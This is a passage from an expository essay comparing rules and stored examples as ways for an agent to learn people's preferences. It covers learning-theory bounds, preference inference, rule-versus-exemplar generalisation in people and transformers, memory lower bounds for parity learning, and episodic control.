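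The bound assumes that some rule fits perfectly, but people make mistakes, so often none does. In that case, a related bound ensures that every rule's error on new cases is within ε of its error on the examples, but it requires $(\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta))/(2\epsilon^2)$ examples. For the 100-bit class, this raises the number of examples from about 1,450 to about 14,600.

The compression bound applies to the schemes of Littlestone and Warmuth, in which an agent keeps k of its m examples and rebuilds all m verdicts from them. If the agent sets k and the interpreter in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rebuilt function has an error of at most

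$$\frac{\ln\binom{m}{k} + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

The proof resembles the previous one. The rebuilt function depends only on the k examples the agent kept, so the other m − k can test it on new cases. The binomial coefficient counts the ways the agent could have chosen those k examples.

With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, keeping 10 of them guarantees an error of at most about 6 per cent. Keeping 100 guarantees only that the error is at most 36 per cent, which is not much better than guessing. The apple cut-off, which needed one of the 1,000 examples, has an error of at most 1 per cent.

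The two bounds measure nearly the same thing. There are about $2^{78}$ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000, so an agent that keeps 10 examples gets about the same guarantee as one that picks one of $2^{78}$ rules. Ten examples with 20 features take 210 bits to store, but the bound counts only the 78 bits needed to pick them out of the 1,000, because their contents came from the data source.

### Covering the space of cases

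An agent can also give each new case the score of its nearest stored example. Suppose each case has d features that range from 0 to 1, and the score never changes by more than L times the largest change in any one feature. If the agent divides the space into cells 0.1 wide and stores the score at the centre of each, every new case lies within 0.05 of a stored one on every feature, so the agent's error is at most 0.05L.

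This coverage takes $10^d$ examples for $d$ features, which is 100 for two features and ten billion for ten. A weighted sum of ten features needs only ten weights, but the agent has to assume that the true score is a weighted sum, while the coverage guarantee holds for any score that changes gradually. The agent needs fewer examples if it knows that most features don't matter. If its similarity measure correctly ignores eight irrelevant features out of ten, 100 examples are enough.

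Coverage limits the error on every case inside the region that the examples cover. The Occam and compression bounds limit only the average error over cases from the same source as the examples. Suppose every purple figure in that source is full and every yellow one is empty. The rules "purple" and "full" then both have zero error on that source, so both bounds support both rules, even though the rules classify an empty purple figure from elsewhere in opposite ways.

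### Why a short rule need not be right

The Occam bound depends on how many rules the agent was prepared to consider, not on whether the rule it chose is simple. The agent's list of candidate rules could be $2^{100}$ random labellings of the 20-feature figures. Each would have a 100-bit index, though almost all would take at least a million bits to write out without the list. If one of them fits 1,450 random examples, the bound guarantees the same 5 per cent error as for a 100-bit class of simple rules. A random list is very unlikely to contain a labelling that fits, so in practice the class has to reflect some knowledge of what people want.

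The agent also has to choose the class before seeing the examples. Otherwise it could invent a language in which any labelling that fits them takes one bit, and the bound would not apply to that language.

Setting a memory budget is one way to choose a small class of functions in advance. An agent with 100 bits and a fixed interpreter can represent at most $2^{100}$ different functions, whether those bits hold a rule or four examples. If the stored rule or examples reproduce 1,450 randomly sampled judgements, the guarantee about accuracy on new cases is the same. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer rules to examples of the same total length, but the two forms differ in whether they can fit the judgements at all.

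*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that the results in "Occam's Razor", the well-known paper by Blumer and colleagues, are sound but don't tell a learner to prefer a simple hypothesis to a complex one that fits the data equally well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives a qualified justification for simplicity, based on the theory's guarantee for learners that minimise error on their data. It therefore advises keeping the model simple, where the model is the whole class of functions from which the learner chooses. A sequel on regularisation, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to learners that give up some fit in exchange for simplicity. Both arguments justify simplicity as a means to a goal, and neither requires the world to be simple.

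### Separating what people want from their mistakes

The bounds assume that each example comes with a verdict. An agent that learns from behaviour has to infer the verdicts, and people often act against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether favouring simple explanations could separate a person's reward function from their planning errors.

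One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the whole policy π looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always outputs π. Without further assumptions, an agent that tries to help can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

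A preference for simplicity usually resolves this kind of problem. But Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and found three very simple pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person.

| Reward function | Planner | Implied view of the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | always follows π | she wants nothing and buys red out of habit |
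| 1 for following π, 0 otherwise | takes the highest immediate reward | whatever she does is what she wants |
| −1 for following π, 0 otherwise | takes the lowest immediate reward | she does the opposite of what she wants |

A program that outputs π needs only a few extra symbols to output any of these three pairs, and every pair that fits contains enough information to compute π. So if the programming language can express the basic operations briefly, the three pairs are within a small constant of the shortest possible length.

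Program length also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. For any pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) has the opposite preferences but produces the same behaviour and is almost the same length. For example, a program that stores a number for each outcome and picks the lowest could describe somebody who sensibly minimises costs or somebody who perversely minimises rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable pair is longer than the three in the table. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. What people consider irrational also varies with their culture and the wording of the question. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour, despite a long search.

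One could reply that these points show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the policy. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might compute what they want and how they plan. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would contain that program plus a few symbols. The original argument would also seem to count against using simplicity in physics, where a theory could put every event into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty. Yet physicists use simplicity successfully.

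The physics comparison doesn't apply here because helping somebody, unlike predicting their behaviour, requires separating their wants from their errors. A reasonable pair determines both the policy and which acts are mistakes. If no short procedure can derive the mistakes from the policy, the pair must contain extra information and so be longer. Nobody knows whether such a procedure exists, and the repeated failure to find one is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't.

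An observer might also learn about people's preferences from what they say, such as that they wish they exercised more. But speech is behaviour too, so the observer needs some assumption about when it is sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think people already share many of them because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

The conjecture about length remains open, but the result about opposite signs doesn't depend on it. A difference of a few symbols in length isn't a safe basis for an agent to decide whether somebody wants a thing or its opposite. Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding assumptions about the true reward or the learner's biases leaves its analysis of which rewards a learner can recover largely unchanged. *Supervised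 Reward Inference* (2025) repeats the conclusion that simplicity is not enough in general, and adds that even when the learner assumes a definite model of behaviour, inference can fail badly if that model is slightly wrong.

Storing examples doesn't avoid the problem. An agent that remembers "she bought red apples" as a good outcome has already assumed that she chose what she wanted.

### The partial-exposure test

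When the verdicts are correct, an observer can test whether a learner generalises by a rule or by similarity. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test with two features, such as colour and shape. The learner sees three of the four combinations, for example a yellow square (AX), a yellow triangle (AW) and a purple triangle (BW), and then has to judge the fourth, a purple square (BX).

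| Figure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| yellow square (AX) | unwanted |
| yellow triangle (AW) | unwanted |
| purple triangle (BW) | wanted |
| purple square (BX) | ? |

Colour is the only feature that fits all three verdicts by itself, so a learner that uses a one-feature rule judges the purple square "wanted". A learner that judges by similarity gives each verdict about half the time, because the purple square shares its colour with a wanted figure and its shape with an unwanted one. Dasgupta and colleagues write that people typically follow the rule.

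The split is exactly even only if the learner uses just the nearest examples. The generalised context model also counts the more distant yellow triangle, so with equal attention weights it leans towards "unwanted", or towards "wanted" if the purple triangle appears twice.

A learner might also fail the test because it hasn't learned the deciding feature. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore compared partial exposure with a condition in which the learner trains only on the two triangles. Both kinds of learner should then judge the purple square by its colour. They measure exemplar bias as the accuracy in this condition minus the accuracy after partial exposure.

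The measure of exemplar-based generalization was first checked on simple models. A linear classifier scored zero, as a rule-based learner should, and a Gaussian process, which judges new cases by their distance to its training data, scored high. Small neural networks scored in between, and larger ones were more exemplar-based.

Then they trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. It judged 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly when no training review contained the word. When it had also seen the word in reviews of only one kind, positive or negative, its accuracy on the other kind fell to 30 per cent. In photographs of faces, a network recognised blond men as men 75 per cent of the time after training without any blond people, but only 60 per cent after training that included blond women. The extra examples were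 correctly labelled, but they made the networks' judgements worse because they covered only some combinations of the irrelevant feature and the label. A rule-based learner could have ignored hair colour.

### Rules from weights and likeness from context

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer can learn a case during training, which changes its weights, or read the case in its context, the input it receives when it answers.

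Small transformers trained on artificial stimuli always followed the rule on the fourth combination when they had learned the other three during training, but chose the two verdicts about equally often when they read the three in context. Chan and colleagues showed BW twice to balance the labels, and found the same pattern without the repeat. The generalised context model predicts different choices with and without the repeat, so it may not describe exactly how the transformers compared cases.

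A language model with 70 billion parameters generalised partly by rule from examples in its context, which were coloured shapes with invented names. The 7-billion-parameter model relied less on rules, and the 1-billion-parameter model generalised almost purely by similarity to the examples. Enlarging the transformers trained on artificial data did not make them more rule-based, but training them on problems that required a rule made them follow rules from context. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that larger models learn more from them. They couldn't test how the language models generalised from information stored in their weights, because they would have had to control the training data.

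These results don't establish that networks generally learn rules when they store examples in weights. The networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained on reviews and faces also stored their examples in weights, but generalised largely by similarity. The artificial stimuli had two cleanly separated features, which may make a rule easier to find.

Two more studies complicate the contrast. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave large pretrained models new information either in context or through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models sometimes generalised surprisingly narrowly, and in some cases models given the same information in context did better. Fine-tuning led to better generalisation when the training data also included inferences the model had made in context. By contrast, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*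 (2026) used artificial formal languages and found that fine-tuning did better in most models when the test strings came from the language they had learned. This result is weaker evidence about rule learning, because a learner can do well on familiar kinds of string without learning a rule.

The variety of the training data seems to matter more than where a model stores it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models learned patterns in which tokens fill different roles. In some training sets, particular tokens always filled the same role, and the test reversed these assignments. Models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, which suggests they had learned which token goes where. Models with larger vocabularies passed even after the most biased training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*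 (2026) compared transformers with predictors that either recognise which training process produced a sequence or work out the pattern from the sequence itself. Which predictor a transformer resembled depended on the number of training processes and the length of training.

Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, reports that none of five ways of presenting input led small transformers to learn a rule. The models, with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters, answered questions about two objects. Training left out one type of question, such as the shape of the right-hand object, though the models had learned about shapes and about the right-hand object separately. All five presentations gave full information, yet accuracy on the missing question ended at or below chance with each. Ootani links this to the similarity-based use of context that Chan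 and colleagues found. But the training questions could be answered by lookup, so nothing in training favoured a rule, and results from models this small are weak evidence about large ones. The preprint also withdraws some claims from its first version.

Language models don't generalise the same way in every subject either. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people extended new verbs by grammatical form, using the relation between active and passive sentences, while language models relied on similarity of meaning. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found the opposite contrast with numbers. In their game, players see a few members of an unknown set of numbers and judge which others belong. The numbers 2, 8 and 16 suggest powers of two, while 16, 19 and 23 suggest numbers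 around 20. People switched flexibly between rules and similarity and could generalise from a single number, while language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

Some tests can't distinguish the two forms. Rules and analogies predict the same answers for regular patterns in language, according to an abstract reprinted in *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought* (Neuroscience News). The study therefore examined how language models turn adjectives into nouns, where English is less regular ("available" becomes "availability" but "selfish" becomes "selfishness"). According to the study's title, the models generalise by analogy.

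None of these later studies gave the AX, AW and BW test to a large current model, so the evidence that larger models rely more on rules still comes from three 2022 language models.

### How people judge cases beyond their experience

An average of stored scores, weighted by similarity, always lies between the lowest and highest stored scores. Suppose an agent has scored apples with a firmness from 1 to 5, and each score equals the firmness. For an apple with a firmness of 9, the weighted average is at most 5, while the rule "score equals firmness" gives 9. The rule is better if apples keep getting better as they get firmer, and worse if an apple with a firmness of 9 is too hard to bite.

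People who judge by stored examples can do well on new cases that resemble what they have seen but badly on cases at the ends of the scale. In *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, 27 people learned to score items with four cues and then judged both familiar and new items. Their typical error was 1.3 on familiar items and 6.8 on new ones. The error on new items was 2.2 without the two most extreme ones, on which all four cues were high or all were low.

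People also differ in whether they tend to look for rules or remember examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* presents these tendencies as stable and independent of working memory, so a preference for rules doesn't seem to come from having too little working memory to hold examples. It describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues in which people could learn categories by surface colours or by a spatial rule. Among people who tended to look for rules, those who saw members of one category mostly in succession found the spatial rule, while those who saw the categories mixed together learned the colours. People who tended to remember examples learned the colours in either order.

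A rule can also be too narrow for the next task. Kattner, Cox and Green (2016), in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, trained some people to tell pairs of categories apart and others to name the category of each item. Both groups then had to distinguish two categories they had never directly compared. As predicted, people trained on pairs tended to learn something specific to those pairs. For example, a feature that separates squares from circles may not separate squares from triangles.

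With experience, people can shift from relying on summaries towards relying on examples. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) trained a model on tasks that a language model had generated. On categories with a nonlinear boundary, prototype and exemplar accounts fitted the trained model's early answers equally well, but its later answers became more exemplar-based, as people's do. This shift makes sense when no short rule fits the category, because each new example then adds information that a summary would lose.

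Even people who know the exact rule may not use it alone. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* examines how similarity to earlier examples affects the way people apply a rule they already know. It models experiments in which people learned a rule with three required features, saw 12 items that satisfied it, and then classified 96 new items that resembled those 12 to different degrees.

### When each form does better

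The number of features that decide a verdict makes a large difference to which form judges new cases better. Suppose an agent wants purple figures, each figure has 20 features, and the agent has stored some random examples. One learner picks at random among the one-feature rules that fit the examples. Another copies the verdict of the nearest example, counting all matching features equally. The table gives the average share of new figures that each learner judges correctly.

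| Examples | One-feature rule | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 100 | 100% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85% |

With three examples, about five wrong rules still fit on average, so looking for a rule barely helps. After ten examples, the agent has usually found the right rule. The Occam bound is higher, at 134 examples, because it covers the worst case, in which the wrong rules are nearly right.

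Judging by the nearest stored example does badly here because 19 of the 20 features are noise. Comparing only colour would remove the noise, but a well-chosen pair of examples works even when all 20 features are compared. If the agent stores a wanted purple figure and an unwanted figure that differs from it only in colour, every purple figure matches the wanted one in one more feature than it matches the other.

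The ranking can reverse in favour of stored examples if the agent considers the wrong class of rules. Suppose figures have 19 features and the agent wants those with more than half of them on. Even the best one-feature rule is right only 59 per cent of the time, however many examples the agent sees. The nearest of 1,000 random examples gives the right verdict 75 per cent of the time. A weighted sum with equal weights would be right every time, but the agent would have to consider weighted sums to find it. Using the nearest example helps when most small changes to a case leave the verdict the same, but it fails completely on parity, where changing any one feature reverses the verdict.

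Rules therefore do best when the verdict depends on a few features, the right rule is among those the agent considers, and the agent has enough varied examples to eliminate the others. Variety matters as much as number, as the failures with film reviews and faces show. Examples do best when the agent has too little data to identify a rule, or when many features matter and stored cases lie close to most new ones. With little data, judgments based on examples depend heavily on the similarity measure, as Wynn and colleagues' results show.

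When a new case is far from every stored example, only a rule can give a verdict outside the range of past verdicts. That verdict is reliable only if people's preferences in the new case still depend on the same features, which cannot be established from the rule's length or its fit to cases near the stored examples. An agent that keeps a few examples alongside its rule can at least measure how far a new case is from them and ask for a judgement when the distance is large.

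## What each form costs to learn

An agent may judge new cases better with a short rule than with stored examples, but it has to find the rule first. That requires feedback (the judgements it collects), computation to turn the feedback into a rule, and working memory during the process. Every later judgement also takes some effort.

Suppose again that an agent wants purple figures and that each figure has 20 features. One learner keeps a list of the 40 one-feature rules and crosses out each rule that a judged figure contradicts. Another stores 1,000 judged figures and gives each new figure the same verdict as the most similar stored one.

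| Cost | Finding the rule | Storing 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| judgements collected | about 10 | 1,000 |
| computation while learning | up to 400 checks of a rule against a figure | none beyond storing each figure |
| memory while learning | 40 bits, one per candidate rule | 21,000 bits |
| memory afterwards | 5.3 bits | 21,000 bits |
| effort per new figure | look at one feature | compare 20,000 features |

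Storing a case takes one step, whatever the agent prefers. Finding a short function requires a search, which is easy here only because the list has 40 entries. If the list had one parity rule for every possible set of features, tracking which rules had been eliminated would take over a million bits of working memory, although the remaining rule would take only 20 bits to store.

### Learning while keeping a goal in mind

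Molinaro and Collins looked for these demands on learning in people. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. Each picture appeared 12 times in a block of trials. In some blocks, people saw "+1" after a correct press and "+0" after a wrong one. In the others, a correct press produced an abstract image that counted as the goal for that trial, and a wrong one produced a "nongoal" image. The computer showed both images with their labels at the start of every trial, so people only had to remember them for a few seconds. People pressed another key to "collect" each successful outcome.

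Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold goals in working memory, the small store for information in current use, which they also need for learning the keys. If the goals stay consistent and have something in common, people form a compressed reward function such as "all goals are purple". They can then move it to long-term memory, which frees working memory for learning the keys.

If this is right, people should learn the keys less well when a block has more goals. In experiment 1, the blocks had one, two, three or four pairs of goal and nongoal images, and the researchers analysed data from 54 people. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose (p < 0.001). Even with one pair, people learned less well than they did from points. They collected the right outcomes about equally often in all these conditions, so they could still tell a goal from a nongoal. However, in blocks with more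 pairs, each image appeared less often and people had more images to confuse.

Experiment 2 kept the number and frequency of goals the same. The goals were four of eight figures like those in labellings A and B. In some blocks a single feature separated goals from nongoals, and in others the parity rule did. (The paper's printed list of parity goals includes an empty green circle, which should be an empty green cross.) The 51 people in the analysis learned the keys better in the one-feature blocks (t(50) = 3.31, p = 0.002). In the second block of each kind, they pressed the correct key 71 per cent of the time with one-feature goals and 61 per cent with parity goals. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

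This is good evidence that goals with a short description leave people more capacity for learning, but weaker evidence that people stored a rule. The generalised context model also predicts that parity goals are harder, so people could have remembered individual figures and, in the one-feature blocks, attended only to the feature that mattered.

Four further experiments tested simpler explanations. The table gives the share of correct presses in blocks with goal images.

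| Goal and nongoal images | People analysed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a new pair on every trial | 90 | 67% |
| one pair for the whole experiment | 93 | 77% |
| a familiar pair on 75%, 50% or 25% of trials, new pairs otherwise | 51 | 66%, 61%, 64% |
| one pair with consistent labels, or with the labels swapped half the time | 51 | 62%, 55% |

People scored 80 per cent with points in both of the first two experiments. When the goal and nongoal images stayed the same for the whole experiment, scores with goals had almost caught up with scores with points by the last two appearances of each picture, at 92 and 93 per cent. People also came to like the goal image more than the nongoal image.

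More repetition alone didn't reliably help (third row). Molinaro and Collins think this is because the new pairs kept the whole set of goals too large to compress. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit.

The last row shows that people did worse when the labels changed (p = 0.002), which suggests that they didn't simply read the labels afresh on each trial. If they had, it wouldn't have mattered that an image was a nongoal earlier. They also made more errors when collecting these outcomes. The drop in collecting accuracy didn't correlate significantly with the drop in learning (ρ = 0.23, p = 0.101), though with 51 people this doesn't rule out a moderate link.

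### Faster recognition and faster learning

People who collected goals more quickly in one condition than in another also tended to learn the keys better there. To study this, Molinaro and Collins used a standard model in which a person keeps a value Q for each key with each picture and updates it after every outcome:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q).$$

Here r is 1 for a goal and 0 for a nongoal, and α is the learning rate. All values start at one third because there are three keys. After one success, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of the chosen key to 0.67, while a rate of 0.25 raises it only to 0.5.

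The researchers let the learning rate, α, depend on how quickly each person collected rewards in each condition. Faster collection went with a higher learning rate. This model used fewer parameters than one with a separate learning rate for every condition, yet it fitted the choices in experiment 1 about as well and those in experiment 2 better. Models that linked collection speed to random errors in choosing, or linked the learning rate to the time people took to choose a key, fitted less well. Awkward goals therefore seem to hinder people when they learn from an outcome rather than when they choose.

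The link is only a correlation. Molinaro and Collins point out that people who have learned the keys expect to succeed and may press the collection key sooner for that reason. Their model takes outcomes already coded as 1 or 0, so it doesn't describe how people reduce several figures to "purple". No participant had to judge a figure outside the set of goals and nongoals, so the experiments don't show whether the compressed function would generalise. The participants were university students, and the researchers excluded 20 of the 71 who completed experiment 2.

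### Searching for a few features that explain many cases

With three features, people could find the one that matters by trying each in turn. In *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) asked how hard the search becomes in a large memory. They represented memory as a table with a row for each case, a column for each of m features, and a column Y for the quantity to explain. If Y is how good each case was, the person is looking for a compact reward function, a weighted sum of at most k features that fits the stored scores. They measured fit by R², the share of variation in Y that the sum accounts for.

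If the sum can use every feature, ordinary regression finds the best weights quickly. The problem becomes hard when the sum must be short. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 features out of 100, and a computer running ten million regressions per second would need more than 22 years to try them all.

Aragones and colleagues proved that, for any target r above 0, it is NP-complete to decide whether some k of the m features reach an R² of at least r. An efficient method that always works therefore probably doesn't exist, since it would imply that P = NP. They proved the same for a version that replaces the fixed limit on the number of features with adjusted R², which penalises each extra feature.

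Their proof translates a known hard problem, exact cover, into a regression. Exact cover starts with some objects and a list of l groups of them, and asks whether one can pick groups that together contain every object exactly once. The translation gives each group j two features, $X_j$ and $Z_j$, and allows the weighted sum to use l features in total. It then creates two kinds of case, all with a score of 1:

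- For each object, there is a case in which $X_j$ is on if group j contains the object. All the Z features are off.
- For each group j, there is a case in which only $X_j$ and $Z_j$ are on.

A perfect fit must use $X_j$ or $Z_j$ for every group, since no other feature can predict the score of that group's case. With only l features allowed for l groups, it uses exactly one of the two for each group, with a weight of 1. In each object's case, the chosen X features must then add up to 1, so exactly one chosen group contains that object. A perfect fit therefore exists if and only if an exact cover does. The full proof adds mirror-image cases, which make a constant term useless, and cases that no feature can explain, which lower the best R² from 1 to the target r.

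The theorem concerns the worst case, and many memories are easier to search. If k is small and fixed, the agent can try every set of k features. For example, 100 features form only 4,950 pairs. If the features are uncorrelated across the stored cases, each feature's contribution to R² doesn't depend on which others are included, so the agent can test them one at a time and keep the best k. Hard cases arise when features overlap, because a feature that looks useful alone may add nothing to a good set. Aragones and colleagues leave open how well a fast method could approximate the best set. They argue that NP-complete problems tend to be hard in typical cases too, but their theorem doesn't prove this for regression.

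Even when a good rule is hard to find, one regression is enough to check it. This is why people can learn from what they already remember when somebody points out a rule that fits it. In the paper's example, Bob changes Ann's mind about whether a country might start a war by asking her to name wars between two democracies. She already knew about the wars but had never sorted them by type of government.

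Two agents with identical example sets can end up with different compact reward functions. An agent that improves its reward function by swapping one or two features at a time may get stuck at one that no such swap improves, and where it gets stuck depends on where it started. It can search again later without asking for new judgements only if it has kept its examples.

### The memory needed to find a parity rule

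Learning some short rules is limited by memory, not computing time. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) studied rules under which an outcome is wanted if an odd number of the features in a certain set are on. For the eight figures, labelling A uses the set containing only purple, and labelling B uses the set of all three features.

With n features, such a rule takes n bits, one for each feature to record whether it belongs to the set. Let x be this list of bits, a the list of a figure's features, and b the verdict, with 1 for "wanted". Then

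$$b = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_nx_n \pmod 2.$$

Each judged figure gives one linear equation in the unknown bits of x. For example, if a full purple triangle is unwanted, then $x_{\text{purple}} + x_{\text{full}}$ is even, so the set contains both features or neither. The learner sees random figures one at a time, each with a correct verdict, and can't return to a figure it hasn't stored.

For n = 100, the finished rule takes 100 bits. Each example takes 101 bits, and the learner needs 100 independent equations to determine x, so storing the examples in their original form takes 10,100 bits. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) gives the number of random examples needed as n + 1 "with high probability". This is slightly optimistic, because 101 examples are enough only about 58 per cent of the time, but the average number needed is only about 102.

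The learner can save memory by using Gaussian elimination to simplify the equations as it goes. Raz describes an efficient version in a footnote. After k steps, the learner has k equations, and each of the first k unknowns appears in exactly one of them. The coefficients of those unknowns follow a fixed pattern, so the learner stores only the coefficients of the other 100 − k unknowns in each equation, plus k verdicts.

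| Equations stored | Coefficients, k × (100 − k) | Verdicts | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| 25 | 1,875 | 25 | 1,900 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,550 |
| 75 | 1,875 | 75 | 1,950 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Halfway through, each of 50 equations can still involve any of 50 unsolved features, and storing these 50 × 50 coefficients is why memory use grows with n². In general, it peaks at about n²/4 bits. At the end, each equation contains a single feature, and the verdicts together form the rule. This version uses about 200 examples because it has to skip roughly half of them. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory could store ten such rules but would not have enough to learn one this way.

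A learner could instead guess a rule, test it on new figures until one contradicts it, and then try another rule. This takes little more than 100 bits of memory. But ruling out a wrong rule takes two examples on average, and the learner would have to go through about half of the 2¹⁰⁰ rules, so it would need around 10³⁰ examples.

Raz proved that every method faces a choice of this kind. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For n = 100, the threshold is 400 bits, four times the length of the rule. That figure only indicates the scale, because the theorem is about growth in n and doesn't give a usable number of examples for n = 100.

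With between n²/25 and n²/4 bits of memory, a learner can use extra examples in place of some of the memory. With 100 features, for example, it could ignore every figure that has any of the last 25 features on. That would leave only about one figure in 34 million, but the learner could use those to work out the other 75 features with around 1,400 bits, and then solve for the last 25.

The proof starts with learners whose memory records a set of equations that x must satisfy. To reach a particular record of n/5 independent equations, the learner must repeatedly see an example from a small set that fits the record. The chance of this is exponentially small in n each time, and it must happen a number of times proportional to n, so the chance of reaching that record is about $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant c. A learner that is likely to get this far must therefore have about $2^{cn^2}$ possible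 records, and telling them apart takes about $cn^2$ bits. The harder part of the proof shows that records of this kind can closely approximate any other use of the memory.

Raz also uses the result to build a cipher, which shows that a rule can be much harder to learn than to use. Two people share x as a secret key. To send each bit, they take a random list a, compute b and add b to that bit. This takes n bits of memory and about n steps. An eavesdropper who sees many pairs of a and b, but has less than n²/25 bits of memory, has almost no chance of working out the key unless the two people use it exponentially many times.

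### What the memory bound assumes

The bound depends on the agent receiving random examples. If the agent can choose what to ask, it can ask about 100 figures, each with a different single feature on. A figure is wanted exactly when its feature belongs to the set, so each answer gives one bit of the rule. The agent needs hardly any memory beyond the rule's 100 bits. A teacher who knows the rule could show the agent the same figures.

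The number of features the rule might involve also matters. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* reports that later work extended the lower bound to sparse rules, in which few features count. The bound can't hold in full for the sparsest rules. If the agent knows that just one of the 100 features counts, it can keep one bit per feature and cross out features as examples rule them out, which takes 100 bits of memory and about ten random examples.

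Reading the examples twice doesn't remove the problem. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a result by Garg, Raz and Tal that a learner with memory well below $n^{1.5}$ bits still needs a number of examples that grows exponentially in $\sqrt{n}$, even if it goes through the same stream of examples twice. Researchers have also proved memory bounds for other classes, including decision trees, but those bounds leave a gap between the memory shown to be necessary and the memory shown to be enough.

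People's preferences probably don't often follow a parity rule over 100 features, but the theorem shows that learning a rule can take more memory than storing it. If a designer sets an agent's memory limit by the length of the finished reward function, the agent may have too little memory to learn that function from random judgements.

### Storing first and compressing later

An agent that hasn't yet found a good function can still act on its stored cases. Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, proposed this strategy for the earliest stage of learning and called it episodic control. When a sequence of actions leads to a larger reward than expected, the agent stores the sequence. If it later reaches a situation from that sequence, it repeats what worked best. They suggested that the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering events, supports episodic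 control.

Lengyel and Dayan compared episodic control with planning in small simulated decision problems. The agent chose one of four actions, moved at random to one of several new situations, chose again and received a reward. A planner used its experience to estimate where each action led and how good the final rewards were, then calculated the best choice. A planner that calculated perfectly did best throughout. But real planning takes a lot of working memory and computation, so they also tested a planner with random errors in its calculations. Episodic control beat this planner when both had very little experience.

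The planner's errors do the most harm at the start because the estimated values of the actions are close together, so a small error can change which one looks best. As the planner gains experience, the estimates spread out and the same errors matter less. The episodic controller outperformed the planner for longer when each action could lead to more situations. But it hardly improved with more experience, because it kept repeating sequences that had happened to turn out well. How long it stays ahead also depends on the size of the planner's errors, which the researchers set by hand.

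*Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria et al., 2016) tests the idea on video games. Its agent keeps a table of the highest total reward it has obtained after taking each action in each situation. In a new situation, it estimates each action's reward by averaging the entries for the most similar stored situations (11 in the Atari games, 50 in a three-dimensional maze environment) and takes the action with the highest estimate.

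One uncompressed screen image takes about 28 kilobytes, and storing every image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes. Blundell and colleagues reduced each image to 64 numbers, in one version with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. They also limited the table to a million entries per action for Atari and 100,000 for the maze, and discarded the least recently used entry when the table was full. At four bytes per number, a full Atari table still takes about a quarter of a gigabyte per action.

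On all five Atari games, the episodic agent learned faster at first than three methods that train neural networks, though some of these methods later overtook it on two games. In a maze level with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, the episodic agent took under 3 million frames to reach a score that A3C, one of the three methods, needed over 40 million steps to match. In a harder level with rare rewards, the episodic agent learned to score above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, and A3C never did. In the simplest level, which had only apples, A3C eventually found a more efficient way to collect them.

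In the Atari games, 10 to 60 per cent of situations exactly matched a stored one, so part of the early lead came from plain repetition. In the maze, fewer than 0.1 per cent matched, so the agent relied on its similarity measure.

Storing only the highest reward works because these games respond predictably to each action. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Once the second lever has given 10, the table stores 10 as its value, and the agent prefers it forever, although its average reward is 0.1. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't suited to such environments.

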